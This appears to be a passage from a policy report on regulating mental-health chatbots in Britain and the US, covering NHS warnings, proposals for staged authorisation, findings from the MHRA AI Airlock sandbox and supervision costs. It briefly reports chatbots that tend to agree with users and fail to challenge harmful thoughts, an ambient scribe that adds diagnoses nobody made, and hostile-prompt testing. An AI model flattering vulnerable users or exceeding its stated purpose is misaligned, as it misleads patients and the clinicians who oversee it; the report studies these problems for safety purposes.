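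Such failures need to be extremely rare because so many people are exposed to them. If a million users a week show signs of suicidal intent, as OpenAI's figure suggests, and a chatbot responds well to 99.9% of them, about 1,000 people a week still get a bad reply. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, a tester would need about 3,000 separate conversations with no failures.

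Even then, the result would apply only to conversations like those in the test. Researchers usually start each test conversation afresh, while real users have long histories with a chatbot. Diel and colleagues note that replies get worse after several exchanges. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) argues for following whole conversations over time instead of scoring the end point. A minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. Others lose sleep or withdraw from people even though no single reply is obviously unsafe.

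Philip Held, a psychologist at Rush University Medical Center who studies care for veterans, gave Military.com the example of a veteran with post-traumatic stress disorder who tells a chatbot about dreading a crowded shop. The chatbot may reply that it is fine to stay at home. That sounds kind, and a clinician scoring only that reply might well pass it. But avoidance is a core symptom of the disorder, and treatment often involves gradually facing what the patient avoids, so the same advice repeated every week could keep the disorder going.

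### Official warnings and the people who are waiting

NHS England warned against public chatbots at least twice in 2025. In September its national mental health director, Claire Murdoch, told people not to "roll the dice" and to use only digital tools "proven to be clinically safe and effective" (Watling, 2025, *NHS urges young people not to use ‘harmful’ AI chatbots as therapist*). Watling names the online course Beating the Blues as an example of what the NHS offers instead. NICE had removed that course from its guidance 19 months earlier because the supplier was no longer trading.

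Adrian James, NHS England's medical director for mental health, gave the second warning before Christmas. He was most worried about people losing touch with reality, because chatbots have "an in-built preference to agree" and fail to challenge problematic thoughts, according to The Independent's *Officials warn against using AI chatbots when seeking mental health support*. He advised people to phone 111 in a crisis, see their GP or refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. In many areas, people who refer themselves describe their symptoms to a referral chatbot. This is consistent with his warning because a clinician reads their answers and the NHS has checks for the product.

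In January 2026 the MHRA published advice for the public. Law (2026), in *New MHRA resources prompt clarity on use of digital mental health tools*, lists the main questions it encourages people to ask:

- Does evidence support what the tool claims to do?
- How does it handle sensitive personal data?
- Is it regulated as a medical device?

These questions help someone choose between two therapy apps. For ChatGPT, the answer to the last question is no, and the first question hardly applies, because the product makes no claim about mental health. Someone who has already decided to use ChatGPT learns from them that it is unregulated, but not how to use it more safely.

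The VA appears to have issued no comparable warning to veterans about public chatbots. Its own AI tools for suicide prevention mostly run in the background and do not talk to veterans in crisis, as Nextgov/FCW points out, so its rules for them offer little guidance on ChatGPT. Other parts of government do offer advice. The agency that oversees the 988 line told Military.com that chatbots should not replace trained counsellors, and asked technology companies to build 988 into their products. In *Knowing when to seek real help* (Minnie, 2026), an article published by an Army hospital in Texas, the hospital's chief of mental health accepts that ease of access is good but distinguishes between using AI as a tool and using it as a replacement for care.

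The VA's silence matters because most veterans who die by suicide have had no recent VA care, so VA clinicians have had no recent chance to warn them. Franklin said an AI tool may be the first place where some veterans talk about their mental health.

Warnings are also of limited use to people who have sought help and not yet received it. Only about half of people with common mental health problems in England are getting treatment, and most of those get medication rather than therapy, according to Centre for Mental Health's *Unequal benefits unequal harms* (2026). Among the chatbot users in Mental Health UK's poll, 24% gave long waits as a reason. People on a waiting list already know that a trained professional would be better, and they may already have made the Talking Therapies referral that James recommends.

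Shorter waiting lists would not end the demand for these chatbots, because more people in the poll (41%) cited ease of access than waits, and another 24% felt uncomfortable talking to friends or family. A long wait also does not make a chatbot safe for someone with psychosis. James's warning is most useful for people with psychosis, who can use the 111 line while they wait.

The Mental Health Foundation's *What is the role of AI in supporting good mental health?* suggests that users notice whether a chatbot leaves them feeling better or worse, and stop using it if they become dependent on it or it supports dangerous behaviour. The charity also suggests giving the chatbot rules, such as that it should help the user plan how to tell a real person what is wrong. A chatbot may not follow such rules reliably, especially in a long conversation, but the advice is at least practical for people who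 already use chatbots.

Clinicians could also help if they knew their patients were using chatbots. *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* found that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, and 63.3% of those had told nobody. Use was higher (27.7%) among those who had discussed their mental health with a doctor in the past six months, so doctors already had a chance to ask many of them about it. A therapist who asks about alcohol and sleep at an assessment could also ask about chatbots and the advice the patient has received.

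## Proposals for authorising generative tools in stages

In Great Britain today, a company selling a generative chatbot as a treatment for depression could probably certify it itself as a class I device and offer it to everyone at once. In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) proposed that new AI models first be offered to a limited number of patients under close supervision, and receive fuller authorisation only if they performed well with those patients.

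The MHRA set up the Commission in September 2025 as an independent advisory body with no legal powers. Its chair is Alastair Denniston, an NHS eye doctor and professor of regulatory science. More than 12,000 people gave evidence to the Commission, and its 44 recommendations cover AI in all health care. BACP said much of the Commission's report is about physical health and called the recommendations a starting point for mental health.

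### What the Commission recommended

The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares staged authorisation to British learner drivers' L-plates. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the early stages would take place at NHS organisations that can show they are ready to manage AI, with extra risk controls and data collection. The commissioners had also considered formally accrediting such organisations, according to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission* (2026).

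Several other recommendations would affect a therapy chatbot at least as much.

| Subject | Recommendation | Possible effect on a therapy chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Device class | Base classes on clinical risk and the product's whole life, and deal with the known limits of self-declared class I | An outside body might have to examine it before sale |
| Updates | Let manufacturers plan changes and get them authorised in advance | The company could replace its AI model without a full new assessment |
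| Monitoring | More regular performance reports, and a process for reporting when performance gets worse | The MHRA would see problems that fall short of a serious incident |
| Enforcement | Stronger powers, including fines | Ignoring the reporting rules would cost money |
| Public information | A searchable record of each device's safety, including adverse incidents | Patients and buyers could look the product up |
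| Contracts | Supplier and health provider each set out the risk controls they are responsible for | A trust would know who must read the alerts |

The change to device classes may matter most. If a therapy chatbot stayed in class I under the current rules, its maker would have no reason to apply for a learner's permit, because it could sell the product without one.

The Commission also wants a clearer definition of a medical device, so that companies know when the law covers their software. The law might then cover some apps now marketed as well-being products, but probably not ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer as a treatment.

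HTN reports that 73% of respondents to the Commission's call for evidence disagreed that the current system does enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought its requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. People who respond to such calls tend to have strong views, so these figures don't represent the public or the NHS workforce.

### The government's response

The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, as MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) confirms. Acceptance does not mean that any of them is in force, and the commitment on staged authorisation is one of the weaker ones. The government will "explore" it, according to Robinson (2026), in *UK Government Backs Plan for Healthcare AI Regulation*, who gives most of the timetable:

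- **December 2026:** draft MHRA guidance on managing changes to AI devices
- **Spring 2027:** a plan for carrying out all 44 recommendations

The MHRA will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and which class they belong in, according to Healthcare Today's *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full* (2026). A therapy chatbot is therefore unlikely to get a staged authorisation before the second half of 2027, and any new law would take longer.

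### How a therapy chatbot might move to full use

The Commission proposed the principle of staged authorisation, and the MHRA still has to design the stages. The following example uses invented numbers to show what the MHRA would have to decide.

Suppose a company has built a chatbot that delivers cognitive behavioural therapy to adults with mild or moderate depression. The company has tested it with simulated patients, including suicidal ones, and wants to offer it through NHS Talking Therapies.

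| Stage | Who can use it | Supervision | Users | Rate of serious harm that could still go unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Patients at two well-prepared services, after a clinician has ruled out high risk | Staff read every conversation by the next working day | 200 | 1 in 67 |
| 2 | Similar patients at 20 services | Staff read every flagged conversation and a random tenth of the rest | 2,000 | 1 in 667 |
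| 3 | Similar patients at any service | Staff read flagged conversations and a small random sample | 20,000 | 1 in 6,667 |

The last column assumes that the chatbot causes no serious harm to anyone in that stage. Even then, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 3 divided by the number of users, at the usual 95% confidence. Each stage therefore justifies only the next one. Finding no serious harm among 200 people is a reasonable basis for trying the chatbot with 2,000, but a poor one for offering it to everyone.

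Real results would be harder to interpret, because some people with depression come to harm whatever treatment they get. If 1% of patients like these attempt suicide in a year, the services in stage 2 should expect about 20 attempts among 2,000 users, though chance alone could make the number vary from about 11 to 29. A chatbot that raised the risk by a third would lead to about 27 attempts, which is still within that range. So besides counting incidents, the company would need a comparison group, and someone independent would have to read the conversations that came before each attempt.

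The MHRA and the company should agree before stage 1 what would pause the process or end it. For this chatbot, the list might include:

- an unsafe reply to a suicidal user, which would pause new referrals until the company had fixed the fault and repeated its tests
- recovery rates worse than those of guided self-help by more than an agreed margin
- much worse results for one group, such as people who speak English as a second language
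- frequent replies outside the stated purpose, such as advice on changing the dose of an antidepressant
- signs that staff had stopped reading the conversations properly

If the underlying AI model were replaced during stage 2, the results from stage 1 would describe the old version. A predetermined change control plan could specify how to test each change and what result would block it. A small change to the chatbot's instructions might require only repeating the simulated conversations, while a new model might send the chatbot back to stage 1.

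The UK government has drafted regulations that would put such plans into law, but only for products that an approved body oversees, according to MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026). The regulations would not apply to class I devices. A therapy chatbot in class I would have no approved body to agree a plan with, so its class would have to be decided first.

A provisional stage also needs an end date. NICE gave the makers of its online depression programmes three years to collect evidence, and two of the three products left the market before the three years were up. A chatbot could similarly spend years in stage 2 while patients rely on it and nobody decides whether it works.

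### What earlier tests found about language models

The MHRA has been trying out parts of this approach since April 2024 in the AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that uses real products to find out where the rules are unclear or do not work. In the pilot, it worked with Philips, Newton's Tree, OncoFlow and Automedica. For the second phase, which ran from April 2025 to March 2026, the MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications. None of the seven was for mental health, but three produced results relevant to therapy chatbots.

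#### A scribe that exceeded its purpose

Tortus AI tested its ambient scribe to find out when it went beyond writing up a consultation and began to influence clinical decisions, for example by adding a diagnosis that nobody had made. The company's staff also wrote the study of hallucination rates that VA inspectors cited. In the scribe test, about 39% of notes from real use showed signs of possible out-of-scope content without active guardrails, compared with 20% with them.

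Those percentages, which come from the company's own case study, count anything that might exceed the product's purpose, so they are not rates of dangerous error. But they are high for a product with a narrow purpose. Unintended content may therefore be common, although it does not turn a scribe into a medical device. A therapy chatbot has many more chances to produce it, because its users can ask it anything.

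Tortus also compared how two safety mechanisms performed in simulation and in real use. One removed hallucinated content and worked well in both. The other was meant to stop people manipulating the model with hostile instructions. It sharply reduced out-of-scope content in simulation but made no significant difference in practice, because clinicians were not trying to trick the scribe. The fall from 39% to 20% therefore probably came from other controls.

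Companies often test chatbots with hostile prompts, and they should do so for therapy products because some users will try to get round the limits. But the Tortus result shows that passing such a test provides little evidence about how a chatbot will behave in ordinary use. Ordinary users are more likely to cause problems by accident, for example by mentioning a new symptom in the fourth week or asking whether to stop taking a tablet.

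#### Harmless features that add up

Numan, a weight-loss company, brought a conversational product to an MHRA workshop and asked when a wellness tool becomes a medical one. Participants first discussed the question in the abstract and gave a lot of weight to disclaimers and wording. When they saw concrete examples, they relied much more on what the product did. They saw general diet advice as wellness support. The same product seemed medical to them once it remembered a user's history, explained their test results and sat within a clinical service, although each feature looked low-risk alone.

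A stress app could change in the same way if its manufacturer added a mood diary, then a memory of past conversations, then a weekly message about how the user's mood has changed since starting an antidepressant. After the third update, the app would arguably be monitoring a patient with depression, even though its stated purpose had not changed. The MHRA's report recommends that manufacturers periodically review all their features together. It also raises the possibility of publishing each product's stated purpose when the manufacturer registers it, because nobody currently verifies those statements for class I devices.

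#### Updates that fail a test

NHS England tested Safe Summarisation, which drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital. The tool's change plan covers new instructions to the model, new reference data, a new underlying model and changes to the monitoring itself. Staff continuously track measures including hallucinations, completeness and whether the record supports each statement. A planned update goes ahead only if it passes set thresholds on those measures.

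A therapy chatbot would need something close to this, but the measures would be harder to define. A summary can be checked against the record, whereas two good therapists might reply differently to the same patient. NHS England's test also confirmed that using one AI model to grade another is not enough on its own, so clinicians would still have to score some of the conversations.

#### Reviewers who stop looking closely

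In real use, Tortus's scribe had a precision of 0.989, so about 99% of what it produced was correct. Workshop participants worried that such reliability makes clinicians check less carefully, so the remaining errors become harder to catch, though this effect had not been measured. They suggested tracking how long clinicians spend on each review and how much they edit, which a service could do cheaply.

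The MHRA concluded that regulators should treat human oversight as something that can change over a product's life. This is more important under staged authorisation, because close supervision in stage 1 would show that the chatbot is safe when attentive staff read everything, but by stage 3 the staff would be busier and more used to seeing good replies.

### The AI in Mental Health Airlock

The MHRA and NICE opened a separate sandbox for mental health on 23 November 2026. Developers of AI products for mental health can apply, according to Business Quarter's *MHRA opens mental health AI testing programme* (2026). The MHRA has in mind products ranging from AI that offers therapeutic support to virtual reality therapy with built-in AI. The charity Wellcome is funding the sandbox until autumn 2028 as part of a wider programme, according to Medical Device Network.

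The MHRA will use the sandbox to study how to assess and manage the risks of such products under device law, and NICE will use it to study how its methods for judging benefit and cost should change when a product contains AI. Companies, clinicians and people with experience of mental illness will take part.

The sandbox is meant to produce practical lessons for developers and regulators. It does not approve products, so a company that completed it would still need to certify its chatbot, fill in a DTAC form and persuade a trust to write a safety case. Companies may advertise their participation as a mark of safety, but buyers should give it no more weight than a listing on NHS England's registry of scribes.

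The new sandbox could still cover questions that the earlier rounds did not. None of the seven products in the second phase held therapy conversations over several weeks, which is where researchers think some of the worst problems with chatbots develop. Assessors could also use the sandbox to work out how many conversations they need to read before they can say that a generative product follows a treatment protocol. The draft British standard for trials of mental health software may help with choosing comparison groups, but it will not specify how many conversations to read.

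The second phase may have given companies too little time. It lasted about six months, and the technical experts involved thought 6 to 12 would have been more suitable. Woodnewton, the consultancy that evaluated the programme, reported that participants most consistently asked the MHRA to turn its findings into clear guidance. The third phase of the main AI Airlock, which opened for applications in October and has funding for three years, focuses on monitoring devices after launch.

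### The FDA's committee and what the VA could buy

The FDA put similar problems to its Digital Health Advisory Committee on 6 November 2025. It asked members to consider a hypothetical chatbot that a doctor would prescribe to adults with major depression, and then riskier versions, including one that people could get without a prescription. The committee, whose advice does not bind the FDA, discussed how companies should test such products, what to compare them with and how to monitor them after launch.

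The order of the FDA's examples resembles the Commission's stages. A prescription product reaches people whom a clinician has diagnosed and can follow up. A version without a prescription lacks both safeguards, so evidence for the prescription product would not be enough to justify it. However, the FDA's examples are separate products with separate applications, whereas the Commission wants a single product to progress as evidence comes in.

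American law is ahead of Britain's on updates to authorised tools. Since 2022, manufacturers applying to the FDA have been able to include a predetermined change control plan, and then make the changes in that plan without a new application. This would help a company that often replaces its model, once it has a first authorisation.

At the time of the meeting, the FDA had not authorised any generative AI device for a mental health condition. It had cleared several app-based therapy courses with fixed content, which the VA could buy as ordinary medical devices. For a generative product, the VA would have three main options:

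1. It could wait until the FDA authorises one for the condition that the VA wants to treat. The VA would still have to follow the White House's minimum practices for high-impact AI.
2. It could take part in a clinical trial. Patients would give informed consent and an ethics board would oversee the study, so this is the option most like stage 1.
3. It could buy a chatbot that its maker sells for general wellness, such as help with stress or sleep, which may not need FDA authorisation.

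The third option is the easiest but the most troubling. If VA clinicians recommended a wellness chatbot to veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, they would be using it as a treatment that no regulator had assessed. The VA seems to have made a similar mistake when it classified VA GPT by its official description.

The White House's exemption for limited pilots also gives the VA a form of early access, but it lacks most of the safeguards in the Commission's version. No outside body sets the conditions for expanding a pilot.

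### Delay, cost and supervision

Denniston argues in *The future regulation of AI in healthcare* that delay can cause harm, because patients miss out on treatments that would have helped them and the small companies that make many of these products may not survive a long wait for approval. This argument has some force in mental health, where patients wait a long time for therapy.

Patients lose something through delay only if the product works, and nobody yet knows whether a new chatbot does. Staged authorisation is a reasonable compromise because it gives some patients early access and uses their experience to decide about the rest. It could help products that now need an approved body's certificate reach patients sooner, but it would add a delay for class I chatbots, and the companies that make them are likely to object.

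A harder problem is whether anyone can keep up the supervision. Participants in the Therabot trial spent about six hours each with the chatbot. Suppose a clinician can read a conversation in a quarter of the time it took to hold. Reading everything would then take 1.5 hours per patient:

200 patients × 1.5 hours = 300 hours

Reading every conversation in stage 1 would take one full-time member of staff over eight weeks. Doing the same for 20,000 patients would take 100 staff over the same period. Five people could read 5% of those conversations, but a single dangerous reply would then have a 95% chance of going unread unless the software flagged it. Supervision at scale therefore depends mostly on how accurate the automatic flags are. Stage 1 is the best time to measure this, because staff are already reading every conversation and can count what the flags miss.

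The cost of supervision also differs greatly between stages. NICE's assessors put clinical assessment time in Talking Therapies at £3.10 a minute. At that rate, reading everything would cost £279 per patient, and reading 5% would cost about £14. More junior staff could do some of the reading for less, but full supervision would still take up much of the time the chatbot was supposed to save.

It is not settled who would pay for the reading. The Commission wants manufacturers, health providers, professionals and regulators to share responsibility, with each party's duties set out in contracts. It does not want front-line staff "left carrying the full weight of post-deployment responsibilities", HTN reports. If suppliers paid, the price would rise and large companies would have an advantage over the small ones that Denniston wants to protect. If trusts paid, they would need staff they don't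 have, since NHS organisations average about one clinical safety officer each. The MHRA would also need more people, and its Airlock report recommends ensuring that it has the capacity to handle more monitoring data.

Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, said the real test would be whether the NHS has "the capacity, skills and systems" to monitor AI at the necessary scale. ai@cam (2026), an AI initiative at the University of Cambridge, says that regulation can set requirements, but local practice on wards and in clinics determines how staff use the tools. Use of ambient scribes has grown faster than either has developed. *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), by HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, says that scribes had already spread through the NHS when it began investigating their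 use in hospitals, and that their safety implications were "not fully understood".

Limiting the early stages to well-prepared organisations would reduce the risk to the first patients, but patients of poorly staffed trusts, who may be waiting longest, would get access last. A chatbot that did well where staff read every alert within an hour might also do worse at a trust where alerts go to a shared inbox that nobody checks at weekends. The MHRA could address this second problem by requiring stage 2 to include some ordinary services and making full authorisation depend on the results there.
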